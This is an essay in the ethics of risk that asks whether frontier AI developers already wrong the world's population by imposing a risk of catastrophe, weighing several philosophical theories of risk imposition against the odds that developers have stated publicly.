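# Does frontier AI development already wrong the world's population?

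## What the charge says and the terms it needs

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders and employees of these companies have said publicly that the technology they are building may kill much or all of humanity, yet they continue to build it. Many critics think the companies should stop. Some also charge that the companies are already wronging everyone alive, even if the catastrophe never comes. Whether someone can wrong people by endangering them when no harm follows is a question in the ethics of risk, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to danger.

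Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are riding with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to open for a ship. The driver, who hates waiting, asks the three of you whether he should jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so you say no.

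Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote in August 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was about to decide on the release of the model GPT-5. Like the driver, Altman hoped for something good and accepted some chance of something terrible. Häggström sees three differences. The taxi story fixes the probability at 1%, while nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are larger on both sides, since GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, and eight billion people might die instead of four. Finally, the driver asks his passengers, while Altman has asked hardly any of the people concerned, perhaps none.

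In Häggström's view, all three differences mean that Altman should show more restraint than the driver. A defender of the companies could read two of them the other way. If nobody knows the probability, it may be very small, and a very large benefit might justify a risk that saving five minutes could not. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and no catastrophe followed. The charge is hardest to assess in cases like this, where an action may have carried a risk but the feared outcome did not occur.

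Others have made the accusation with different analogies. In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused governments of a "dereliction of duty" for allowing companies to play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", as quoted by Newport in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The victim of Russian roulette gets nothing out of the game, the taxi passengers get five minutes, and a gambler may intend to share his winnings. Choosing any of these analogies therefore means taking a view on the benefits, so it is safer to state the charge without one.

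### The argument in five steps

1. Frontier development raises the chance that each living person dies.
2. By the developers' own account, the rise is not trivial.
3. Exposing people to such a risk without adequate justification wrongs them, even if nothing happens.
4. No adequate justification is available.
5. So the developers are wronging every living person now.

Step 1 makes a causal claim. It describes the companies' work as risk imposition, which means acting in a way that raises the probability of harm to someone else. A catastrophe probability is a stated chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers most or all people. To interpret such a figure, one needs to know which of those outcomes it covers, over what period and on what condition. It is easily confused with the per-person risk, which is the chance that a given individual dies from the catastrophe. The per-person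 risk equals the catastrophe probability multiplied by the share of people the catastrophe would kill. If there were a 10% chance of an event that killed half of humanity, a person picked at random would face a 5% chance of dying in it. Unlike the taxi, which has one driver, frontier AI is being built by several companies, so one can also ask about each company's marginal contribution, which is how much its own activity adds to the risk, given what the others would do without it.

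Step 2 concerns what the developers believe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, including disasters from deliberate misuse of AI. Such beliefs matter because developers who hold them cannot plead ignorance of the danger. Häggström rejects the idea that the heads of the companies might be unaware of it, because they have talked about it so often.

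Believing in a danger does not make it real, though, and someone who rejects a good part of step 1 can still accept step 2 and think the conduct reckless. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents running on language models could, on their own, become superintelligent and threaten human existence. He is still angry with the companies, partly because he expects serious harm well short of extinction and partly because they press on with something they themselves call potentially lethal.

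Step 3 is the moral principle. Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a similar one in *Principles for the AGI Race*, where he asks developers not to impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". This is a stricter standard than step 3, which requires only adequate justification. But he also claims less, because someone could accept his rule about what developers should refrain from doing without thinking that a developer who breaks it has wronged anybody in particular.

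Step 4 is the claim that no justification on offer is good enough. The candidates include the expected benefits, the agreement of the people exposed, and the claim that a rival would build the same thing anyway. Häggström lists some of the companies' motives: the belief that someone else will do it if they don't, the belief that it is better for them to do it than a competitor, confidence that they can handle the technical problem of controlling the systems, and commercial incentives. He adds that explaining what people do does not automatically excuse it. That is true, but some of these explanations may also be excuses, so each needs examining separately.

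If steps 1 to 4 hold, step 5 follows. The charge does not require that anyone at an AI company wants anyone dead. The entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick from a high building onto a person with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. The charge against the developers resembles the second case, except that the developers have estimated the odds of harming people and published them.

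### Harm, wrong and risks that come to nothing

Harming someone means making her worse off, while wronging her means breaching a duty one owes her. The two often go together, as when a man breaks your arm in a fight he started, but either can occur without the other. We can harm people without wronging them, as Bowen and Goodrich (2025) observe in *In defense of no one*. For example, a baker who opens a better shop across the street may ruin the old one without breaching any duty to its owner. Conversely, a guest who reads your diary while you are out and never mentions it has wronged you, even though your life goes no worse.

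The charge depends on wrongs like the one in the diary case, because the people exposed to the risk from AI have so far mostly gone on living as before. An unrealised risk is one that somebody imposed but that never led to the harm it threatened. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has imposed such a risk on every pedestrian along the way. Philosophers tend to prefer a starker case. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024), A plays Russian roulette on B, who is asleep. A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and B stays asleep and feels no fear.

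Nearly everyone agrees that A should not have done this. Smith thinks B would also say that A had violated his rights, and he points to several signs that B would be correct. A's pleasure in the game, however great, could not justify what he did. B or a bystander could justifiably have used force, even extreme force, to stop him. Unless A had a strong reason or excuse, it would be legitimate to punish him, perhaps severely. All of this is true even though B is no worse off than if A had stayed at home.

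The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example with another bridge that bears on whether a good outcome can make an act right. A very heavy transport has to cross the bridge once, and there is a 50% chance that the bridge collapses unless engineers reinforce it first. They don't reinforce it, and it holds. Utilitarianism is the theory that acts should be judged by the good and bad they produce. Under one version of it, only the outcome that actually occurred counts, so the engineers' decision was right. The entry notes that this conflicts with most people's moral intuitions.

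A case closer in scale to AI is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Before it, some of the Manhattan Project's physicists worried that the explosion might start a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. As Häggström recounts, three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead, and physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire. The project still imposed a risk on everyone then alive if risk is relative to what people could know at the time, but not if risk is a feature of the physical world, because the chance of ignition was zero all along. Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know the test was safe. The charge against AI companies also relies on this evidence-based sense of risk, since nobody can run the coming decades many times and count how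 often catastrophe occurs.

Some philosophers hold that B is harmed after all, because bearing a risk itself makes someone worse off. In *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, Placani separates the question of whether a risk of harm is a wrong from the question of whether it is a harm, and thinks some risks are both. The claim in step 3 is only that imposing the risk can be a wrong.

Russian roulette is an easy case because A has no justification for pointing a revolver at anyone. Smith compares it with a man making toast. There is some chance, on the order of one in billions, that his toaster starts a fire that kills his neighbour, yet the neighbour surely has no right against his making toast. Driving is similar, because everyone who drives through a town slightly raises each resident's risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that society could not function if the residents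 had an absolute right against any such increase. The entry suggests that each person has a right against exposure to risk, but that other considerations can override this right. It calls the task of working out when they do the "exemption problem".

The charge therefore needs the idea of a pro tanto ("to that extent") wrong, which is an act that wrongs someone unless it is adequately justified. Smith discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. You fall suddenly ill, and the only drug that can save you is in another man's stockpile. There is no time to ask him, so you take what you need. You have knowingly infringed his property right, yet it seems you were permitted to. Some philosophers call an infringement a "violation" only if it lacks sufficient justification, so they would say you infringed his right without violating it. If you had taken the drug to sell it, you would have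 wronged him. Even if you took it to save your life, you should plausibly replace it afterwards, so a justified infringement may still leave you owing him something.

A frontier developer can therefore answer the charge in two ways. It can argue that the risk it imposes on each person, like the risk from making toast, is too slight to need excusing. Or it can concede that the risk is serious but argue that, as with the drug, the reasons for imposing it are good enough.

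### Unwise, wrong, and wronging someone

People who object to frontier AI often conflate the complaints that building it is unwise, that it is wrong, and that it wrongs particular people. A man who puts his own savings into a failing restaurant is unwise but wrongs nobody. Someone who fells a thousand-year-old tree on his own land for fun arguably acts wrongly, but it is hard to name a person he has wronged. The charge in the five steps is the third complaint, and the people allegedly wronged are the world's population of about eight billion.

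An act wrongs someone when it breaches a duty owed to that person. In an example from Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, Jay-Z promises Beyoncé to be faithful and then is not. He does wrong, and he also wrongs Beyoncé, because he owed it to her to be faithful. Philosophers call a duty owed to someone a directed duty. *Does it matter whether we do wrong?* (2015) argues that morality would lose nothing by dropping the bare notion of a wrong act and asking only who wrongs whom. The two notions differ even if one rejects that argument, and Häggström's essay contains both. His main conclusion is that the companies' present course is "morally impermissible", which is a judgment about their conduct. He also remarks that going ahead without clear democratic consent looks like "an injustice against all of us", which identifies everyone as a victim.

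The remedy depends on whether frontier development has victims. If it is only unwise, or wrong in the way that felling the tree is wrong, the remedy is for the companies to choose better or for governments to make them. If it wrongs people, each of them has her own complaint, and the company would owe her a duty of repair. That may mean stopping, disclosing what the company knows, acknowledging the wrong, paying compensation or reducing the risk that remains. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell also ties wrongs to complaint. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he holds that rights determine who can demand what in advance, while wrongs determine who has special standing to complain afterwards. Cornell thinks that suffering an injury from wrongful conduct is enough to give a person that standing. People exposed to an unrealised risk have no such injury,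 so their standing would have to come from the exposure itself, and step 3 is the claim that it can.

The steps of the argument need different kinds of evidence. The companies' conduct bears on step 1, because it shows who is exposing whom, since when, and how much any one company adds to the risk. The developers' own statements test step 2. Moral theories of risk bear on step 3, and on how good a justification must be to count as adequate in step 4. Models of expected benefit and opinion polls also bear on step 4, since large enough gains might justify the risk, and so might the agreement of the people who bear it. The law and practice of repair bear on step 5, because they show what existing institutions require of those who have put others in danger. Risk figures bear on how much the risk rises for each person, and therefore on the reply that the rise is too small to wrong anyone. Surveys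 of experts test whether those figures are firm enough to support an accusation.

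## What moral theories of risk imply for AI development

Suppose that a frontier developer's work adds a 1-in-100 chance of killing everyone alive. The catastrophe never happens, and most people never learn that they were in danger. Because it would have killed everyone, the developer's marginal contribution to each person's risk of death is also 1 in 100.

The 1-in-100 figure is a stipulation that lets us put the same questions to every theory: whether the company wrongs people now, whether the answer depends on what they know, and what could justify going ahead. The risk is much smaller than the one in six of ordinary Russian roulette and vastly larger than the one in billions of the toaster. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths (probability times number of people) is 80 million, though the actual number would be either zero or eight billion.

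### Views that find no victim

The view most favourable to the company is that only harm that actually happens can wrong anyone. This view has some support in tort law, which lets injured people sue those who injured them. Adar and Perry observe in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, and they quote one scholar who writes that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". Adler argues in *Risk, Death and Harm* that imposing a risk in the frequentist sense, where a probability is the rate at which an outcome occurs in similar cases, should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if liability requires harm.

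Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, adopts the usual baseline for judging harm, which is how you would have fared without the event. By this baseline, nobody in the test case ends up worse off, so the company has wronged nobody and has nothing to justify. What people know matters only indirectly. Bowen notes that if the victim of a roulette player hears about it the next morning, she may become afraid, buy a lock or move house, and these are harms. Similarly, someone who reads a developer's warnings and gives up a long-held plan may have a complaint. The company would then have more victims if it spoke more candidly, and it could avoid having any by keeping quiet.

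This is an odd result, and the view has other problems. It implies that the sleeper in the roulette case has no complaint against the player. It also implies that people can't know whether developers are wronging them until the outcome is known, and if the outcome is bad, nobody will be left to complain. The legal rule supports the view less than it seems to, because a rule about who may collect damages can leave open whether the defendant wronged someone.

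Act consequentialism, best known in its utilitarian form, also implies that there are no victims, but for a different reason. Under risk, it usually judges acts by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Risk Ethics*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, points out that this method is strictly impersonal. A large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another. The method also doesn't distinguish between exposing yourself to a serious danger for some gain and exposing somebody else to it for the same gain.

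The company's act is therefore wrong if the expected losses, including 80 million expected deaths, exceed the expected benefits, and right otherwise. Whether people know about the danger makes no difference, apart from the worry that knowing causes them.

A consequentialist who thinks the gains from frontier AI are small will condemn the company developing it as firmly as anyone. But she won't think the company owed anything to any particular person. On her view, gains to people not yet born could outweigh the deaths of people alive now, and the living would have no special ground for objecting. So consequentialism can support a demand that the company stop, but not the charge that the company is wronging the world's population.

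### Whether risk is itself a harm

Someone who thinks that wronging people requires harming them can still find victims in the test case if exposure to risk is itself a harm. The line about damages comes from Finkelstein, who defends this idea in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) and calls it the Risk Harm Thesis. If the thesis is true, the 1-in-100 chance of death made everyone in the test case worse off, including those who never heard of it, and the company needs a good reason for imposing it.

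*Is Risk a Harm?* also defends a Chance Benefit Thesis, which holds that a chance of gain is itself a benefit. Finkelstein sees no basis for treating chances of gain differently from risks of harm. The Chance Benefit Thesis is useful to a developer. If a company's work gives you a 1% chance of an early death and also some chance of a cure for a disease you will get, it has both harmed and benefited you, and you are better off overall if the chance of a cure outweighs the risk for you. The same work would then leave some people worse off overall and others better off, depending on their age, health and what they want from life.

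Bowen takes Finkelstein to hold that a risk can make people worse off even if they never notice it and nothing happens, because they want not to be at risk and exposing them frustrates that desire. He replies that people want to be free of risk only because they don't want the harm, not for its own sake. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, Dan wants snow in the mountains so that he can go skiing. It snows, but Dan never goes, so the snow does him no good. By the same reasoning, someone who wanted to be safe from AI only in order to stay alive, and who did stay alive, is no worse off for having been at risk.

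Bowen's other objection is that treating risk as a harm gives the wrong amount of total harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock, another has a 25% chance of the same shock, and both are shocked. If risk is a harm, the first person has suffered more in total, which seems false. It seems just as false that people who died in an AI catastrophe would have lost more if its probability had been 10% rather than 1%.

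Finkelstein answers that when the harm does occur, it absorbs the harm of having been at risk. Bowen doubts that this works. If the shock scores 100, and exposure to the risk alone scores 50 for one person and 25 for another, then the same shock makes the first person worse off by a further 50 and the second by a further 75. He concludes that risk is either never a harm or a harm only in a small range of cases, so its moral importance must come from somewhere else. These objections are strong, but they do little to help the developers, because Bowen never doubts that the roulette player's act matters morally and rejects only one explanation of why it does.

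### Rights against exposure

A more direct explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk. In one version, the right covers only risks above some threshold. Smith cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's book *The Realm of Rights* (1990) for this idea, although Bowen reads Thomson as seeing its appeal but denying that we have any rights against risk. For the sake of argument, Smith sets the threshold at 1 in 500,000. The risk in the test case is 5,000 times as high, and it would still be ten times a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The company therefore infringes the right of every living person, whatever they know. A strong enough reason might justify the infringement, but pleasure could not, just as it could not in the roulette case.

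David McCarthy, who devised the case of the life-saving drug, drops the threshold. On his view, imposing any risk on someone, however slight, infringes a right, but is permissible if the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on that person. In the test case this means eight billion infringements, again regardless of what people know, and the company must show that its reasons are good enough. If a company cut its contribution to one in a million, it would owe nobody an explanation under Smith's version, because the risk would fall below Smith's illustrative threshold, but it would still owe everybody an explanation under McCarthy's wider right.

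One argument for the wider right uses an example about toxic waste. A man can dump a chemical in a pond that he shares with one neighbour, who then has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exposed to a harmful amount. Or he can dump it in a river with a million people downstream, each of whom then has a one-in-a-million chance. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between those figures, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, even though dumping in the river has an almost two-in-three chance of harming somebody. McCarthy's view gives the more sensible answer, because it implies a million infringements in the river and one in the pond.

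The people downstream of the river face separate risks, which add up to a high chance that at least one of them suffers. In the AI test case, all eight billion people live or die together, so the chance that anybody dies is 1 in 100, the same as the chance for each person. A threshold on individual risk would therefore also limit the chance that anybody dies, but it could still fail to account for how many people would die at once.

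AI developers don't intend to put anyone at risk of death, which would help their defence if McCarthy is right about intentions. He thinks they explain why playing Russian roulette on someone is worse than making toast, even when the chance of death is equally tiny. The roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the toast-maker merely foresees one. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast if he plays roulette on his sleeping neighbour, using a gun picked at random from a huge set in which only one is loaded. The man only wants toast, but Smith thinks that what he does is hardly better than playing for the thrill. The developers hope for a much larger gain, so the example doesn't show that they are acting wrongly. But it does suggest that their defence has to rest on the size of that gain, because the absence of ill will adds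 very little to it.

### Lost options and unchecked power

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues that even if exposure to risk doesn't lower a person's welfare, it sets back her interest in autonomy by narrowing the range of options open to her. He compares imposing a risk to laying a trap, which takes away the option of safely stepping where it lies, even from someone who walks elsewhere and never hears about it. As a review in Jotwell notes, Oberdiek accepts that his argument must work for risk in its purest form, without counting any distress the victim may feel. For most people, the risk from frontier AI development is of this kind.

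The comparison with a trap fits AI badly, though. A trap makes one path dangerous and leaves the others safe, so it gives people a reason to go another way. The company's 1% chance of ending a person's life early is the same whatever she chooses to do, so it makes no option worse than the rest. Oberdiek himself accepts that some risks do not affect a person's autonomy, such as a trap in a remote forest that the person will never visit.

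Bowen makes a related point about playing Russian roulette on someone who is asleep. The shooter risks removing all of her later choices, but if the gun doesn't fire, she wakes up with as many as she had before. A defender of Oberdiek could reply that the company has taken away the option of living without this risk, but that only restates that people are exposed to it. Bowen also objects that babies and people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease lack the autonomy that the theory protects, although playing roulette on them is plainly wrong. So the theory gives doubtful support to the claim that frontier AI development already wrongs adults, but leaves open whether it wrongs infants. Even where the theory applies, it mainly explains why imposing a risk needs a justification, not what would count as a good one.

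Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, locate the wrong in the relationship between the people who impose a risk and the people exposed to it. One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona. Google was testing self-driving taxis there in 2018, and some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a Mr. O'Polka, whose wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

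Although the cars did the family no physical harm, Maheshwari and Nyholm think the company wronged them through what republican political theorists call domination. A person is dominated when somebody else can use power over them at will and with impunity. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could change his mind at any time.

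Maheshwari and Nyholm list power differences, dependency and arbitrariness as the marks of a dominating risk. The test case involves a power difference, because a farmer in Malawi can't expose the company to a comparable risk. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that its own staff run the same 1% risk, because Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that even equals can dominate each other, as when two drunk drivers endanger one another. People are more dependent the harder it is for them to get away. A swimmer who dislikes her coach's methods can find another coach, but nobody can move out of range of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

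Arbitrariness comes in degrees. Laws that allow officials to inspect or stop a company reduce it, to the extent that the laws work and the people at risk can use them. Competition may make a company feel that it has little choice, but it gives the people at risk no control over what the company does.

On this account, the company in the test case wrongs people whether or not they know about the danger. It would still dominate them if it paused its work, as long as it alone could decide when to restart. Giving people a say in the decision and some means of contesting it would help. Maheshwari and Nyholm give little weight to benefits here, and think the O'Polkas' objection would stand even if the family eventually gained from self-driving cars.

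They are less convincing on why the complaint would stand. Against the objection that drivers and frisbee players also impose risks on others at their own discretion, they reply that the benefits of driving and frisbee often outweigh the domination. If so, it isn't clear why the much larger benefits that AI companies promise couldn't outweigh it too. The companies' much greater power may explain the difference, but the argument needs more than the claim that the complaint seems to survive.

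Another objection to Maheshwari and Nyholm's account is that, in some of their cases, the real wrong may be power that existed before the risk. When an employer exposes a cleaner to a virus at work, for example, the risk may be only a symptom of the power the employer already had. This objection has less force for AI, because a developer usually has no earlier power over a stranger on another continent, and the risk itself makes her dependent on the company. But the account, like Oberdiek's, has trouble with small children. It relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination, which concerns how adults treat one another, and Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that the wrong done to a child may need another explanation.

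### The verdicts compared

| View | Does the company wrong people now? | Does it matter whether they know? | What could justify the act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harm that happens counts | No | Only if knowing causes fear or disruption | It needs no justification |
| Act consequentialism | No, though the act may be wrong | Only if knowing causes fear or disruption | Larger expected benefits, to anyone |
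| Finkelstein: risk is itself a harm | Yes, unless justified | No | Good reasons; a chance of benefit may also cancel the harm |
| A right against high risks | Yes, unless justified | No | A strong reason, but not pleasure |
| McCarthy: a right against any risk | Yes, unless justified | No | Reasons that sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder |
| Oberdiek: risk narrows options | Doubtful for adults, no for infants | No | Largely left open |
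| Maheshwari and Nyholm: unchecked power | Yes, at least for adults | No | Giving people control; benefits count for less |

The table omits contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, because its implications depend on whether one judges a risk by each person's prospects beforehand or by how people fare in each outcome.

Most of the views in the table imply that the company wrongs at least some people, but they should not be counted as independent evidence. Philosophers developed several of them to explain why Russian roulette and drunk driving are wrong, so these theories tend to imply that anything similar is wrong too. A harder test is whether such a theory can imply that the company acts wrongly without also ruling out everyday activities that carry some risk to others, such as making breakfast.

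### The problem of paralysis

If imposing any risk on people wrongs them, then people wrong others by driving to work, which could cause a crash, or by making toast, which could start a fire. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people could do almost nothing without wronging someone. A frontier AI company therefore has an easy reply to critics who rely on this principle, which is that they also wrong people by the same standard.

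McCarthy accepts that everyday risks infringe people's rights but holds that the infringements are usually permissible. Smith finds it jarring that one person's preference for toast over bread could be enough to override another person's right. This is known in the literature as the "cheapening of rights". If such a minor preference can override a right against risk, a developer's ambition to cure diseases should easily override it too.

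McCarthy could answer that a larger risk needs a better reason. A 1-in-100 chance of death is ten million times as high as a one-in-a-billion chance, so a reason that excuses the toast may not come close to excusing the company. This saves the theory from absurdity, but the right then works much like a harm to each person that is weighed against the reasons for the risk. That gives individuals more protection than consequentialism does, but less than people usually mean by a right.

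The other responses try to show that making toast and driving infringe nobody's rights in the first place. One response is to set a threshold of risk below which no right is infringed. Everyday risks fall below it, while roulette and the company's work, at 1 in 100, fall above it. The company can dispute that figure or divide the work up. Suppose the 1% is the sum of 10,000 decisions to train a model, release it or give it new tools, each of which adds one in a million. Each decision would then fall below the threshold of 1 in 500,000, and the company would never have infringed anyone's right. Smith acknowledges that the risk an action poses can depend on how broadly the action is described. For AI, a threshold makes sense only if it applies to a company's whole programme of work, and even then several companies could divide a large risk among themselves.

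Smith also shows that a threshold can permit outrageous acts. If someone puts one bullet in one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping man, the chance of killing him is 1 in 600,000. That is below the threshold, yet it would still be right to stop the shooter by force. Smith proposes measuring risk by normalcy as well as probability. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need special explanation. If a man's toaster killed his neighbour, that would need an explanation such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If he killed his neighbour playing roulette, it wouldn't need one, no matter how many revolvers there were. A right against risks that are high in this sense would therefore forbid the roulette but allow people to use toasters.

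We can't tell from the stipulated 1% which of the two cases AI resembles. If a catastrophe would require several unrelated failures, each with its own explanation, AI is like the kitchen fire. But a catastrophe might instead happen because a company succeeded in building a system more capable than people and then couldn't control it. That would need much less further explanation, so the risk could count as high in Smith's sense even if its probability were far below 1%.

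Smith tentatively links normalcy to responsibility. The toast-maker isn't fully responsible for the fire, because it resulted partly from circumstances he was unaware of and couldn't control. A developer who has publicly described how a catastrophe might come about can't claim to have been unaware of that possibility. Smith also allows that people may have a right against risks that are high in either sense, in which case a 1 in 100 risk would be enough, whatever the explanation.

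Another way to justify everyday risks is to treat them as a fair exchange. You and I each put up with the risk from the other's driving, and we both get where we are going. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that driving is possible as a social activity because people depend on one another to impose only small risks and to take precautions. Making toast is an even simpler case, since the neighbours who bear the risk can make toast too.

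AI development fails this test because hardly anyone can impose a comparable risk in return. Paying for a chatbot doesn't entitle a customer to endanger the rest of the world. Extending the entitlement to others wouldn't help either. If 100 companies each added an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the combined chance would be about 63%. Driving is different because everyone can drive and most people will still get home safely.

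AI developers exchange risks with one another, since a catastrophe caused by one company would also kill the staff of the others. But the rest of the world's population is not part of this exchange, just as pedestrians are not part of the exchange of risks between two drunk drivers.

The most promising defense for developers is the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's answer to the exemption problem. He holds that a person's right not to be exposed to risk gives way if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

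Under Hansson's test, a car that passes your house needn't benefit you, as long as the road system as a whole does. Even people who don't drive may benefit enough, because roads bring them ambulances, groceries and visitors. Playing roulette on a sleeping man fails the test however low the risk, because he gets nothing from it. Smith rejects the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that activities such as mining and running trains differ from low-risk roulette because they are a normal or important part of people's lives. He argues that playing low-risk roulette on people would hardly be better if it were a long-established custom. Hansson's test is consistent with this, because the victims would still have to gain from the custom.

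In the test case, it is unclear whether there is a system at all. Drivers need licences, and they are subject to speed limits and courts that they don't control. A developer can claim to be part of a system only to the extent that comparable rules bind it and its rivals. It is also unclear whether the arrangement is equitable. Everyone bears the danger equally, but investors and paying customers will probably gain more than a subsistence farmer. Pedestrians also benefit less from roads than motorists do, so unequal benefits may be acceptable, but they need some defence.

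The condition that the system work to the exposed person's advantage is harder to meet. Hansson applies it to each individual, so an average gain for humanity isn't enough. A 1-in-100 risk may be worth taking for someone dying of a disease that AI might cure in time. It may not be for a healthy twenty-year-old who wants little that AI could give her, and then her right not to be exposed to it still stands, even if billions of other people benefit. If the rest of Hansson's conditions were met, the company would be wronging only the people for whom the risk isn't worth taking, which might be a great many but not every living person.

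A developer can reply that the system to judge is technology as a whole, which includes electricity, vaccines and air travel as well as frontier AI. All of these have carried risks, but nearly everyone alive is better off because of technology overall. If drivers needn't justify each car to each pedestrian, perhaps developers needn't justify each technology to each person it puts at risk. This is a reasonable reading of Hansson's test and the developers' best argument under it.

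The argument depends, however, on people surviving the technologies that go wrong. A society harmed by a dangerous chemical can ban it and still benefit from the next discovery, so the gains may make up for the losses. Nothing could make up for a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the system's good record so far comes from survivable risks.

Maheshwari and Nyholm add to Hansson's test the condition that the system must not involve domination. Money alone wouldn't satisfy this condition, because people can be compensated and still be under someone's power. A developer might pass Hansson's test by paying everyone on earth a generous share of its profits, but it would fail theirs if it still decided by itself when to train the next model.

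## What developers have said about the chance of catastrophe

Step 2 of the charge is that developers regard the danger as more than trivial. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a LessWrong forum post, lists among them Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and notes that no Meta executives signed. The signatures appear genuine, since the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* describes checking them by email or personal contact.

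The statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was one in a thousand could have signed it. Anything more definite has to come from what individuals have said.

Amodei, the company head best known for giving a number, put the chance of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25% in the interview mentioned earlier. A syndicated article on NDTV gives the same range for things going "really, really badly". He has since moved away from such figures. When CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him in September 2026 how likely AI was to kill people, he said he "used to talk in that kind of way" because it was easy. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he now prefers to say that the chance of something going wrong is "very low" if the world takes the right path and could be higher than 10% if it takes the wrong one. That month he also told the UN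 Security Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly", as quoted in The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Altman avoids giving figures. When a reporter asked him on 30 July 2026 for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity, he called the odds "very low" and refused to give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Six weeks later, Shontell asked him about a figure of 10% in an interview for Fortune, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026). He replied that he didn't know how anyone could make such an estimate, but that companies should not be taking a risk of that size, "whether it's 10 or eight or six", as reported in Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk "unacceptable"*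 (2026). *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats an older remark of his, that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, that puts the odds above even, but it sounds like a joke and it would be unfair to treat it as a forecast.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace but doubted that research itself would slow down. He did not give a probability of catastrophe with his endorsement.

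The bluntest statements came from employees. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon, who wrote when he resigned from Anthropic that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), replied that he put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people). CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, added that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

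| Speaker | When and where | Outcome | Chance | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | May 2023, joint statement | Extinction | None given | None given | None |
| Amodei | Interview, quoted in 2025 | Disaster "on the scale of human civilization", including misuse | 10–25% | None given | None |
| Amodei | September 2026, CNN | "Something going wrong" | "Very low", or possibly above 10% | None given | Right path, or wrong path |
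| Altman | 30 July 2026, to a reporter | AI wipes out humanity | "Very low" | None given | None |
| Altman | 11 September 2026, Fortune | AI kills everyone | No estimate; 10% would be "unacceptable" | By the end of the decade | None |
| Musk, head of xAI | September 2026, endorsing Amodei | None named | None given | None given | None |
| Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | AI "could kill us all" | None given | By the end of the decade | None; reports what others believe |
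| Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026, post on X | AI "could kill all humans" | Above 10% | "Within the next decade" | None |
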